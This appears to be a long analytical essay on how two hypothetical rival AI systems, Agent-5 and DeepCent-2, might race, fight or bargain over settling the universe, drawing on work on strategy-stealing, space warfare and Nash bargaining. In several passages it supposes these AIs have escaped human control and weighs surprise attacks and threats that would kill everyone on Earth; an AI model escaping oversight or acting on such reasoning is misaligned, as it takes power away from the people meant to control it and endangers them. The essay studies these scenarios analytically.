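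A system that answers to humans could also be slower to copy its rivals. Dai pointed out that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to approve it, and that an AI that defers to people even when they are mistaken will do worse than one that freely pursues its own goal. Christiano replied that people could simply ask their AI to gain flexible influence while keeping them in control. The AI could then plan as well as its rival, but its owners would have to trust plans they could not understand.

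### The case for restraining locusts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), treats locusts, or pure expanders, as the hardest case for strategy-stealing. In ordinary wasteful competition, rivals who want galaxies for some other purpose would both gain from agreeing to stop burning them, but a locust has no such reason to agree. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster and not consider anything wasted. If conquest were practical, a locust could also force its neighbours into an arms race and would be happy to keep building weapons.

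Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values might be a handicap. A system might refuse to lie, have fragile humans to protect, or spend resources guarding against changes in its values when a careless rival would not. It might also lose because it takes time to consider whether its strategy is acceptable.

These disadvantages apply only against particular rivals. A paperclip maximiser with a strict rule against lying would have the same handicap as an honest altruist. Carlsmith admitted in answer to a question that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he was free to choose the value system that would cause the most trouble. The process that creates AI systems might never produce a locust. In the 2026 thread on strategy-stealing, one of Dai's critics also thought that strongly locust-like values were unlikely.

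Carlsmith still worries that a system that begins by wanting resources for some purpose might gradually come to want them for their own sake, and that this could help it compete. He concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where it involves locust-like values. Possible measures include a ban on creating such systems and enforced limits on space colonisation, reproduction or military power.

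He also finds these measures frightening. An authority strong enough to stop locusts could become a tyranny, or could suppress growth and discovery to protect its own position. He compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. In a race between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, restraint might also come too late, because once both systems had escaped human control, only they could restrain each other.

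A commenter on the talk thought Carlsmith overestimated the danger. They put the chance that space is defence-dominant at perhaps 80%, and inferred that leaving locusts completely unrestrained might lose about 20% of the expected value. If Agent-5 and a locust would otherwise split the universe equally, that loss would reduce Agent-5's expected share from 50% to 40%.

The calculation assumes that the locust would certainly conquer everything if defence is not dominant, which may overstate the loss. It also assumes that a locust gains no extra territory when defence is dominant. But strong defences protect only the sites a system already holds, and a faster locust could still reach unclaimed ones first. The commenter's estimate therefore has to account for Shulman's argument about speed as well as whether settlers can defend their territory. Forethought makes the related point that secure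 borders would not remove the incentive to race for territory outside them.

Another commenter named two dangers that might be as serious as locusts. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. A participant in the discussion put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at around 40%. If it is, a system with very few resources might be able to trigger it. The other danger is that a rush to launch would disadvantage anyone who wanted to reflect first.

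Agent-5 could avoid part of this second problem by launching first and choosing its goals later. Shulman had noted that a probe could carry an order to obey later instructions instead of a complete goal. If we ignore the expansion of space, a probe at 0.99c would take about 1.01 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away, and a radio message sent 10 million years after the launch would still arrive first. Agent-5 would have millions of years to choose its goals, but every colony would depend on whoever controlled the transmitter and on being able to recognise forged messages.

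### When competition decides the outcome

Assadi asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland could feed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity, and organising the whole world to prevent it was impossible at the time.

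Assadi describes three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to results nobody wants.
- Strong coordination between independent actors could do the same without a central authority.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each actor ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

With two rival AI systems, the first would mean that one took control before the race began, and the second would mean that they reached a bargain and kept it. Assadi places Shulman's argument under the third. Patient settlers compete hard for a while but can turn to their own goals only once they are safe. While farmers took over the continents, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were safe in this way until ships could reach them.

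If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where the second probability assumes that there is no world government and the third that there is neither government nor coordination. Assadi does not argue for particular values. If they were 60%, 50% and 20%, the minimum would be 6%. To get the figure below 1% without changing the first two, one would need to be about 97% confident in a strong defensive advantage.

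Competition between AI systems does not inevitably change their values. If Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 were equally strong, equally patient and able to preserve their goals exactly, competition might force both to expand and build weapons forever without changing what either wanted. Neither would have chosen that future, but selection would not favor one set of goals over the other. Assadi treats a change in values as a separate way for competition to shape the future. Such a change can do lasting damage even if the competition ends, because whoever then gets to choose already has different values.

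### Do separated copies keep the same goals?

Settlers who expand first and pursue other goals later must keep those goals throughout the journey. Assadi gives several reasons to expect that an AI could do this much better than a human society can. An AI need not age or die, so no successor with different opinions has to take over, and somebody could restore an earlier version if its goals changed.

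Error correction is very effective against random damage. Suppose a probe keeps seven copies of its goals, and each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping. If the probe takes the majority value for each bit, it would get a given bit wrong only about once in 3 × 10²² attempts. More copies would reduce the risk further.

But settlers would make an enormous number of probes, and faults in design or manufacture could affect all seven copies at once. If one colony in 10¹⁵ ended up with different goals, there would be such colonies at about 10 million of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. This would hardly matter if the changes happened after the surrounding stars were settled and each colony could defend itself, because the altered colonies would hold only one part in 10¹⁵ of the territory. A single change near the start of the expansion could be far worse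 if it produced a faster settler with thousands of empty galaxies ahead.

Copies can also come to disagree even if their data stays intact. If Agent-5 gave colonies in two galaxies the same goal and let them learn for a million years, they might reach different conclusions about what that goal required. This seems especially likely for a goal as vague as a rich and happy life. Hanson expects minds to stay coherent more easily over short distances than long ones, and expects tensions between local and distant plans to resemble conflict between people. Tomasik notes that human values change considerably even when evolution puts little pressure on them, so removing selection would not by itself keep copies alike.

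Agent-5 could forbid its colonies to reinterpret their goals, but this would also preserve its own early mistakes. Carlsmith warns against this kind of stasis, in which nothing can ever learn or grow. As a compromise, Agent-5 could let colonies learn about the world while they raced, with a sealed copy of the original goals kept for later. A colony would still have to want to restore those goals, or have a neighbour able to force it to.

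If the goals of Agent-5's colonies did diverge, a locust would not necessarily benefit. Ten colonies that disagreed about what makes a good life could all still want more territory and defend it. Diverging would weaken them against the locust mainly if it made some of them impatient, careless or hostile to each other. Strategy-stealing could therefore preserve the influence of Agent-5's descendants while Agent-5's goals disappeared.

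### Whether the winners would do any good

Shulman compares Eudaimonians, whom he describes as good, with Locusts. If the two split the universe evenly without waste, that would be half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it. By the same reasoning, a small share can be worth a great deal. Christiano suspected in 2013 that altruists with only 1% of the resources would create most of the value in the world, because other people would rarely use theirs to create large numbers of happy lives.

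Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, is much less hopeful, and thinks that space colonisation guided by human values would be more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. Future people might, for example, run detailed simulations of wild animals and so recreate on a vast scale the suffering that evolution has caused on Earth. One of Shulman's critics similarly worried that the AI on a failing probe might experience something like starvation. Shulman thought that the computation a settled star could support would outweigh this, because industrial machinery and engines leave comparatively little room for computation.

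A universe full of locusts might contain more of value than the name suggests. Carlsmith points out that successful locusts would have to be highly intelligent, and that consciousness might come with any mind able to reflect on itself. Constant competition could also produce a changing variety of life instead of copies of the same machine. He is more doubtful about pleasure and kindness to the weak, because these may not help anyone compete. He still considers the chance of a terrible outcome too high to accept without restraint.

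Shulman's argument therefore gives humans only limited reassurance about Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. It suggests that either system could probably keep up with a pure expander, whether it planned to fill its galaxies with happy people or with paperclips.

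## Borders, conquest and defence between settled territories

A system that keeps up in the race still has to hold what it claims. How hard that is depends largely on where the borders lie, because most weapons become more or less effective with distance.

### Borders between rivals from one solar system

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have no natural border at the start. If their probes fly at the same speed, the AI that launches first reaches every star first, and neither gets ahead if they launch together. A border would form only once each has its own base and settles further stars in short hops from there.

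Suppose the two bases are d light-years apart, both frontiers spread at speed v (as a fraction of the speed of light), and Agent-5's frontier starts T years earlier. The border runs through all the points that are vT light-years farther from Agent-5's base than from DeepCent-2's. This surface is a hyperboloid, which curves around the later starter like a bowl and looks like a cone from far away. DeepCent-2's share of everything distant is the fraction of the sky inside the cone:

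(1 − vT/d) / 2.

With bases 10 light-years apart and frontiers moving at 0.8c, DeepCent-2 gets half the distance between them if it starts at the same time as Agent-5, 30% if it starts five years late and 10% if it starts ten years late. If it starts twelve and a half years late, it gets nothing, because Agent-5 has already reached DeepCent-2's base.

A difference in speed matters even more. If both started together but Agent-5's frontier moved at 0.80c and DeepCent-2's at 0.79c, Agent-5 would eventually surround its rival. DeepCent-2 would keep a ball of space about 400 light-years in radius, with roughly a million stars, and Agent-5 would get the rest. *Capturing the cosmos*, by the physicist Jay Olson, gives a similar example for longer flights. A probe at 0.51c reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before one at 0.50c, which could be enough time to take the whole galaxy.

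### Borders between distant origins

Most research on borders concerns alien civilisations that start in different galaxies. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) compares their growth to a phase transition such as boiling, in which bubbles appear at random places and grow until they fill the space.

The typical size of a bubble depends on how common the starting points are. Sandberg puts the median distance to the nearest neighbour at about 0.55 × λ^(−1/3), where λ is the number of starting points per unit of volume. With one starting point per cubic billion light-years, that distance is 550 million light-years, and neighbours that started at the same time would meet halfway. On Ord's figures, each would end up with about a million galaxies on average. Sandberg advises a civilisation that knows λ to concentrate on targets at distances of around λ^(−1/3).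 Nearer space contains few galaxies, and others will probably have taken those farther away. If civilisations are so rare that the meeting distance lies beyond the reachable universe, competition gives them no reason to hurry.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" alien civilisations that expand at a common speed and visibly change the space they occupy. Using the history of life on Earth and the absence of visible aliens to fit the model, the paper estimates that each civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The model assumes that civilisations stop peacefully when they meet, so it provides no evidence that borders between them would hold.

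Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, also assumes that neighbours neither share nor fight. He calculates what happens to a civilisation that sees a rival begin expanding 3 billion light-years away and immediately launches its own probes at the same speed. If both expand at 0.5c, his formulas give the civilisation 35% of the volume it would claim without a rival. This falls to 6% at 0.9c and 0.6% at 0.99c, because the light from the rival's launch took billions of years to arrive and a faster frontier follows more closely behind it. If two such rivals are visible at right angles to each other, the civilisation will be enclosed on every side at speeds above about 0.76c.

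Olson mentions that the expanding "civilisation" might well be a carelessly designed superintelligent AI, since acquiring resources helps with almost any goal. His geometry would apply to such an AI without change. He expects borders to be thin, with few shared galaxies, because settlers would fill a galaxy in much less time than they take to cross between galaxies. This reasoning holds for rivals that start far apart, but Agent-5's and DeepCent-2's probes could reach every galaxy within days of each other, so shared galaxies might be normal.

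### How cosmic expansion freezes borders

The expansion of space eventually makes some borders permanent. Ord puts the farthest distance from which settlers could send a message home at about 8 billion light-years. That is half the radius of the reachable universe, so only an eighth of the volume lies within it. Olson points out that if probes travel at nearly the speed of light, seven out of eight galaxies they settle can never report back or send a fleet home.

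The expansion of space would eventually end most wars between galaxies by carrying them out of each other's reach, but only after several times the present age of the universe. On the standard cosmological model, two galaxies now a billion light-years apart can reach each other for roughly another 50 billion years, and two that are 100 million light-years apart can do so for about 90 billion. Galaxies that gravity holds in one group stay within reach indefinitely.

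### The case for defence dominance

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a November 2025 essay that war between galaxies is strongly defence-dominant, meaning that taking territory requires far more resources than holding it. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours presented the argument to a wider audience in 2026. Millidge imagines the Milky Way defending itself against Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. He assumes that each side uses all its galaxy's energy and has reached the limits of technology, and that nobody can travel faster than light.

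The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. Millidge proposes combining beams from solar swarms across a whole galaxy to put 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, onto a target a few hundred kilometres across. The target would have no warning before the beam arrived. Millidge says the beam would vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds. By their own figures it would take about a millisecond, but this error doesn't affect the argument.

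A larger problem is that every beam spreads. Light of wavelength λ from an aperture of width D spreads over a distance L to a spot of radius

r = 1.22 λL/D.

Millidge thinks apertures thousands of kilometres wide are enough. With infrared light of 1 micron and an aperture of 1,000 kilometres, the spot at Andromeda's distance has a radius of 29 million kilometres, about a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Shrinking the radius to 300 kilometres would require an aperture nearly 10¹¹ metres wide, about two-thirds of the Earth–Sun distance. An anonymous web critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises the same problem but gives a width of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times more than its own formula requires.

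An array that wide might be possible for a civilisation that surrounds stars with solar collectors. It would have to keep its parts aligned to within a fraction of a micron, and any gaps between them would send much of the light elsewhere. But narrower arrays could still destroy a planet with a blurred beam. If a whole galaxy's arrays, each only 1,000 kilometres wide, aimed Millidge's 10³⁵ watts at the Earth, it would absorb enough energy to blow it apart in about 14 hours.

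Aiming is the attacker's main difficulty. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the beam takes as long to get back, so the attacker must predict where the target will be 5 million years after that light left it. To hit a star system with a 300-kilometre spot, the attacker would have to know the target's average sideways speed to within about two billionths of a metre per second. In principle, Millidge's telescopes could measure a quiet star's motion that precisely over a million years. Planets' positions are harder to predict because the planets pull on each other, which makes small errors grow.

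### Habitats that keep moving

The main defence Millidge proposes is to leave places where an attacker can predict the target's position. The defender would extract hydrogen from its stars and distribute it among billions of fusion-powered habitats, each of which changes course at random. A change of one metre per second moves a habitat about 1,050 AU in 5 million years. An attacker with 10³⁵ watts could still hit everywhere the habitat might be with a beam 900 times as strong as sunlight at Earth. But if the habitat changes its speed by 100 metres per second, the same power spread over its possible positions is a tenth as strong as sunlight at Earth. Small changes in speed therefore protect each habitat very well, and the attacker would have billions of habitats to find.

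Moving would protect the habitats but not hide them, since they would give off as much waste heat as a solar swarm doing the same work. Spreading out would also slow communication between them. A signal crosses a planet-sized computer in a fraction of a second but takes a year to travel between habitats a light-year apart. A system that aims to run one enormous, fast-thinking mind would therefore lose much more by dispersing than one that aims to support many small, separate communities.

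Millidge also suggests sheltering behind a large black hole. This seems a poor idea because a black hole bends passing light inwards. According to the anonymous critique, this would focus the beam behind the black hole.

### Projectiles, fleets and replicators

A projectile launched at close to the speed of light can search for its target as it approaches, which a laser beam cannot do. It needs no explosives, because at 0.9c a one-gram fragment carries as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT.

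Unlike a laser, a projectile gives warning, because light from its launch arrives first. A projectile from Andromeda arrives about 280,000 years after that light at 0.9c, and about 25,000 years after it at 0.99c. If the defender misses the launch and first sees the projectile by light that left it a light-year away, it has 41 days at 0.9c or less than four days at 0.99c. Millidge proposes sensors far outside the galaxy to detect projectiles early, and clouds of dust to damage them and make them glow. A gram of dust hits a projectile travelling at 0.9c with as much energy as a gram of the projectile would have delivered to its target, so the attacker supplies most of the energy for this defence.

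The defender can also use lasers to push projectiles off course instead of destroying them. One objection, from the anonymous critique, is that deflecting a million-tonne projectile from a light-hour away would take about 10²⁰ joules. Even if that is right, launching the projectile at 0.9c takes over 10²⁶ joules, so the defender needs about a millionth of the energy the attacker does. This difference in energy is the best support for Millidge's conclusion, though a projectile with its own engine could steer back on course until its fuel ran out.

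Breaking up projectiles before they arrive would make them harder to stop. A million tonnes in one-gram pieces could put a fragment on every three square kilometres of a disc a million kilometres in radius. A habitat with 41 days' notice could escape by accelerating at a thousandth of Earth's gravity, which would move it 60 million kilometres, but an hour's notice would be too short. Launching the million tonnes would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in a third of a second. An attacker with a whole galaxy could keep this up for a very long time, so the defender's sensors would have to keep working under constant bombardment.

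An invasion fleet must also stop, and braking would give it away. Its exhaust would point at the defender, perhaps for thousands of years, and a magnetic sail would heat the gas around it. A fusion rocket stopping from 0.6c must start braking with about 340 times the mass of its payload, so Wiblin's estimate that equipment for slowing down roughly doubles what the fleet must carry understates the problem. The survivors would then face a defender with a galaxy's industry close by.

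Small replicators seem a more serious threat. Millidge expects an attacker to wear down the defences and then slip in self-replicating probes, which would build weapons from wreckage and strike targets only a few hundred or thousand light-years away. The defender would have to find almost every probe before it multiplied. A working industry gives off heat, so it would be hard to hide for long, and the defender would already hold the best sites. But Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator weighs only 30 grams, and a galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars to watch. Defence dominance is least certain here, because one missed probe may be enough for the attack to succeed.

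An attacker might also send only a message containing hostile software or arguments designed to change the defender's goals. A message travels at the speed of light, needs no braking and takes few resources to send. Millidge thinks defenders would have the advantage here too, since modern cryptography favours them and an AI could check its copies for changes. A cautious system could refuse to run anything its rival sent, though this would make negotiating harder.

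### Close neighbours

The defender's advantage depends heavily on distance. If an attacker beams the full output of a Sun-like star at a habitat, the habitat must be able to reach any point in a disc 2 AU in radius to force the attacker to spread the beam to the strength of sunlight at Earth. The table shows how much the habitat would have to change its speed between the attacker's last observation and the beam's arrival.

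| Distance to the attacker | Time since the attacker's last observation | Change of speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 17 minutes | The speed of light |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 470 metres per second |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 2 millimetres per second |

Habitats could protect themselves against attack from a neighbouring star if they kept moving, but planets and solar swarms could not. Millidge agrees that attack and defence are much more evenly balanced inside a galaxy, and expects defenders to have only a slight advantage.

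Within one solar system, dodging would be useless against a beam that powerful. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would start in the same solar system, with their industries minutes apart. Whichever AI fired first might destroy its rival's launchers before the rival could respond, so a surprise attack could be more tempting before the race than at any later time. Olson reaches a similar conclusion about human groups that hope to settle the universe. A later, faster probe can overtake an earlier one, so the group that launches first has a reason to stop everyone else from launching. He warns that this could give a fanatical group a motive to attack the rest of humanity.

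Young colonies would also be easy targets. A probe travelling at 0.8c has to brake to deliver its payload, so even with the efficient fusion rocket that Sandberg assumes, it must weigh about 300 kilograms to deliver a 30-gram replicator. For the same mass, an attacker could launch about 10,000 projectiles of 30 grams, each with the energy of a large nuclear bomb. The projectiles would need guidance to find the colony, but a colony only a few years old might have little defence against them.

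This makes Millidge's result much less reassuring for rivals from the same solar system. His result applies to galaxies with one owner and a mature industry. If Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 both landed in every galaxy, each galaxy would begin with two young industries a few light-years to a few thousand light-years apart. Millidge expects short wars when settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time. Strong defences would then protect the winner.

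### Unequal and unprepared rivals

Millidge also assumes that the two galaxies are about equally strong. Suppose an attack takes k times the resources needed to defend against it. If k is 100, a system with 64 times its rival's resources cannot overwhelm a rival that puts everything into defence. If economies double every month, a six-month head start gives Agent-5 that 64-fold advantage. A seven-month head start gives it a 128-fold advantage, which is enough to win by brute force. No good estimate of k exists, and the 80% chance of defence dominance suggested in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk was only a personal guess.

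Conquering a territory can be possible without being worthwhile. If the defender commits resources D to defence and an attacker needs k times as much to win, conquest is worthwhile only if kD is less than the territory's value, W. When k is 100, a defender that commits 2% of the territory's value forces an attacker to use twice what it would gain. A defender that commits nothing is open to conquest however much the physics favours defence.

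Humanity is an example of an unprepared defender. Wiblin points out that a hostile civilisation in a nearby galaxy could have seen life on Earth long ago and destroyed it with a laser. He takes humanity's survival as evidence that no such civilisation exists nearby. The absence of hostile neighbours would not protect humanity from an AI system in its own solar system.

### Destroying what an invader wants

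A defender that can't keep its territory may still be able to destroy what the invader wants. Sandberg treats claimed sites as safe from attack because of this scorched-earth threat.

The more resources an invader uses in an attack, the less of the site the occupant has to destroy to leave the invader with a loss. If the attack uses resources worth a tenth of the site's value, the occupant has to destroy more than nine-tenths of that value. If it uses only a thousandth, the occupant has to destroy more than 99.9%. The threat to destroy the site is therefore least effective against attacks that take few resources, which is when the defender needs it most.

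The occupant also needs enough time to carry out a threat to destroy the system's resources. About a week of a Sun-like star's energy output could blow apart a planet like the Earth. Scattering the star would take tens of millions of years of its own output, and somebody could still collect the gas. Settlers might feed the star to a black hole instead, but black holes also swallow matter slowly. The threat is therefore much more convincing for factories, computers and planets than for stars, which hold nearly all of a system's mass. A surprise laser attack might also leave nobody to carry out the threat. An automatic system could solve that problem, but it could also go off by mistake.

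Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. Agent-5 might want to stop DeepCent-2 from creating suffering, or to remove a neighbour that could attack it later. It would lose little if DeepCent-2 destroyed its own territory, and might count this as a success. The threat to destroy the territory should work better against a locust that wants the site for further expansion. But a locust that also competes with the occupant for sites elsewhere would gain something from the occupant's losses.

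### A standoff that lasts

If neither side can gain from conquest, each galaxy will probably stay with whoever settled it first. Millidge argues that even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by staying at home than by attacking its neighbours. Wiblin adds that an AI that objects to a neighbour's behaviour could probably change it using fewer resources through trade than through war.

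Millidge notes that an attacker willing to spend resources for no gain could still bombard a galaxy almost indefinitely. The defender would spend less energy than the attacker but could never safely build near its stars again. Even if no attack ever came, the defender might lose nearly as much by guarding against one, because a laser gives no warning and the arrays that power a peaceful industry could also serve as weapons. Permanently using 1% of the Milky Way's stars for defence would make about 2.5 billion stars unavailable for anything else. Both sides would give up resources in this way for as long as they distrusted each other.

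The burden of defence would matter less to a locust, which would readily keep building weapons, than to a system that needed dense computers or planets full of fragile people. So even a perfectly stable border could favour one kind of system over another.

A standoff would also leave each system free to do what it liked inside its own borders. This would protect a good society from a bad neighbour, but it would equally protect a system that runs simulations full of suffering. A standoff would not protect anyone from a physical disaster that could spread across borders, such as vacuum decay.

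### Whether a settled universe would be at war

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes counted a lasting readiness to fight as war, even when nobody was fighting. By that definition, a standoff between armed civilizations in different galaxies is war. Phil Torres, who writes about existential risk, used Hobbes's ideas to argue that space settlement would probably lead to constant conflict.

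Torres's *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) argues that humanity's descendants on different worlds would develop different bodies, minds, languages and beliefs, until they could no longer understand or trust each other. Each group would arm for its own safety, and its neighbours would see the weapons as preparation for an attack. This is the security dilemma, in which even peaceful groups can frighten each other into war.

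On Earth, governments help solve this problem by keeping order between people who do not trust each other. Torres thinks the delays between stars would make a government in space too slow to do the same.

Torres also doubts that deterrence could replace a government. With billions of species in space, a victim might not know whom to punish. New weapons have often appeared before defences against them, and a species that feared a future attack might decide to strike first. In a related journal article, Torres concluded that humanity should delay colonising space for as long as possible.

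The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who co-wrote the aestivation paper with Sandberg, rejected nearly every step of this argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, but he largely agrees with Millidge about the fighting. Defenders would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in information, supplies and concentration of force, unless the attacker had far better technology. They could also destroy everything except the stars before surrendering, and an attacker that wanted resources could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere.

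The last point holds only while unclaimed stars remain. A race between AI systems would end when none were left, and anyone who wanted more territory would then have to take it from someone else. Ćirković thinks that a fully occupied galaxy would push settlers towards other galaxies in the Local Group, but this would only postpone the problem.

Ćirković also dismisses claims that weapons could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would take tens of millions of years. This is a fair reply to the most extreme claim, but an attacker could kill almost everyone in an unprepared galaxy without moving any stars.

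Ćirković's argument about motives seems weaker for AI systems. He attributes war mainly to aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives, all products of natural selection that he expects minds that are no longer biological to leave behind. He grants that different goals could also cause conflict, but wants evidence that they would lead to war. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could fight over a galaxy that both could use, without feeling aggressive, if each expected to gain more from fighting than from leaving the other alone.

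He also expects competition to eliminate systems with strange goals. In his example, a system that maximises spaceships would quickly defeat one that maximises paperclips if both started with equal resources. Shulman's argument suggests otherwise, because a patient paperclip maximiser would build the same spaceships until it was safe.

Ćirković is more convincing when he accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. Messages cross the solar system in hours and reach nearby stars in years, delays comparable to those that ancient empires managed. Only delays of thousands of years or more make government hopeless in the way Torres describes. But attacks also work best at the distances that allow good communication. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could talk easily before launch, when either might gain most from a surprise attack. Millions of years later, they might be fairly safe from each other but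 too far apart to settle a dispute.

Torres's argument applies less well to two AI systems than to billions of species. With only two suspects, a victim would usually know who had attacked it, and exact copying could prevent much of the drift that creates distrust. If the copies did diverge over millions of years, deterrence would become harder, because a projectile that had changed course between galaxies would give little sign of which faction had launched it.

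## Bargains to divide the reachable universe instead of racing

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could avoid both a race and a war by agreeing on how to divide the reachable universe before either launches a probe. Until then, their industries are minutes apart by radio, and each can watch what the other builds.

### What a bargain would save

In Wei Dai's two-galaxy game, players who race for the second galaxy burn half a galaxy between them and end up with 0.75 galaxies each, while players who agree to split it evenly end up with 1 each.

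The players still have to decide how to share that saving. Economists start from the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a bargain. Here that is 0.75 galaxies each, and neither player would accept less because it could expect more from racing.

Many divisions leave both players above 0.75. The best-known rule for choosing one is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. If A and B would get d_A and d_B without a bargain, the rule selects the possible outcome (u_A, u_B) that maximises

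(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B).

If both parties value resources in proportion to their amount, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half the saving.

Suppose A owns 0.7 of the first galaxy and B owns 0.3. Each would still burn 0.25 in a race and win half of the second galaxy, leaving A with 0.95 galaxies and B with 0.55. A bargain saves half a galaxy, which the Nash solution splits equally, giving A 1.2 and B 0.8. A starts with 70% of the resources and ends with 60%, because its extra wealth doesn't help it win more of the second galaxy.

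Avoiding conflict is probably a stronger reason to bargain than saving fuel. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that a race would burn very little fuel, a bargain wouldn't save much. But if both systems' probes landed in every galaxy within days of each other, they might fight billions of short wars and then guard their borders forever. Either system might also attack the other before the probes launch.

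### What the weaker side can offer

In Sandberg's model, the richer system can win every site if it can see its rival's plans. If Agent-5 expects to win everything, it has little reason to give DeepCent-2 a share in return for not racing. If the race would use up the equivalent of one galaxy out of 20 billion, a bargain saves that galaxy, and the Nash bargaining solution gives DeepCent-2 half of it.

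DeepCent-2 can get more only if it has a better alternative or can make Agent-5's alternative worse. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the losses. In the second row, DeepCent-2 has a tenth of Agent-5's resources and keeps its targets secret. In the last two rows, it has a 10% chance of winning a war.

| If there is no bargain | DeepCent-2 expects | Agent-5 expects | Lost | DeepCent-2's share of a bargain |
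|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race with public plans | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.5% |
| A race with secret plans | 5% | 94% | 1% | 5.5% |
| A war that destroys a fifth of everything | 8% | 72% | 20% | 18% |
| A war that destroys three-fifths of everything | 4% | 36% | 60% | 34% |

Secrecy is worth about 5% of the universe to DeepCent-2, which makes a bargain hard to verify. Agent-5 would want to inspect DeepCent-2's launchers, but if the talks then collapsed, Agent-5 would know which targets to take first. DeepCent-2 might therefore refuse inspections until it had received something it could keep even if the talks failed.

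Delay is a weak threat if it affects both sides equally, because few galaxies move out of reach each year. But if both systems can launch at top speed, sabotage that delayed only Agent-5 by a week could let DeepCent-2 reach every galaxy first.

DeepCent-2's threat of war is believable if it expects nothing from a race, because war would still get it a 4% share. If it could get 5% from a secret race, though, it would do worse by starting a war, which is more destructive. It could then get the 34% in the last row only by convincing Agent-5 that it would start a war against its own interests.

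### Threats that nobody carries out

The same rule explains why destructive threats can be so profitable. If all amounts are fractions of the total, DeepCent-2's share of a bargain is

(1 + d_D − d_A) / 2,

where d_D and d_A are what DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 would get without one. Only the difference between them matters. A system that could credibly threaten to leave both sides with nothing would get half of the universe, however weak it was otherwise.

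Dai used a related argument against strategy-stealing, which is that only some parties can credibly threaten to burn down the world or to risk doing so. He described a toy game in which the players reach an efficient bargain and nobody takes the risky action, but the more cautious or altruistic player still gets less. That player cannot copy its rival's strategy, because the rival would know the threat was a bluff.

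Suppose two equally strong systems could fight a war that would leave each with 40% of the universe and kill everyone on Earth. One cares only about its share. The other considers the deaths as bad as losing another 20% of the universe, so the war is worth 20% to it. The formula gives 60% to the system that cares only about its share and 40% to the other, even though they are equally strong.

Caution has a similar effect. Suppose two systems would get nothing without a bargain. One values resources in proportion to their amount, and the other by the square root of that amount. The second system is more cautious and would prefer a guaranteed quarter of the universe to a 49% chance of all of it. The Nash bargaining solution gives it only a third.

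One of Dai's critics expected negotiation to be easy, partly because strongly locust-like values seemed unlikely. Dai replied that he knew of no result showing that easy negotiation makes strategy-stealing work, even approximately. He seems right, because easy negotiation prevents waste but does not determine who gets the resources it saves. A system that cares less than its rival about what a war would destroy can also gain from threats, even if its values are not locust-like.

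Agent-5 could discourage threats by sometimes refusing to give in. Suppose it considers 18% a fair share for DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 demands 20% and threatens a war that would leave itself with 4%. If Agent-5 refuses slightly more than one time in eight, DeepCent-2 would get less than 18% on average, so it would do better to ask for 18%. If DeepCent-2 demanded 34%, Agent-5 would have to refuse more than half the time.

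This policy works only if DeepCent-2 knows about it in advance and roughly agrees on what is fair. Otherwise, some of the refusals end in war. An altruistic system would also have to be willing to let the catastrophe happen occasionally, and its rival may doubt that it would.

### Why rational rivals might still fight

War destroys resources that the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that rational parties ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that there are nearly always settlements that both states in a dispute would prefer to a risky and costly fight.

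Suppose A wins a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fraction d. A then expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer a bargain if A's share is between

p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d.

The range of splits that are better for both sides than war is exactly as wide as the fraction of resources the war would destroy. If Agent-5 has a 90% chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, Agent-5's share in those splits is between 72% and 92%.

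In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to a possible war between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He gives a different upper limit, (1 − p)(1 − d), which must be a slip because it would leave no room for a bargain between equals. He also warns that the model becomes uninteresting when one side is vastly stronger. People who step on anthills don't negotiate with the ants, because the conflict does them almost no harm. If Agent-5 had 64 times DeepCent-2's resources and could win without much damage, it might not negotiate either.

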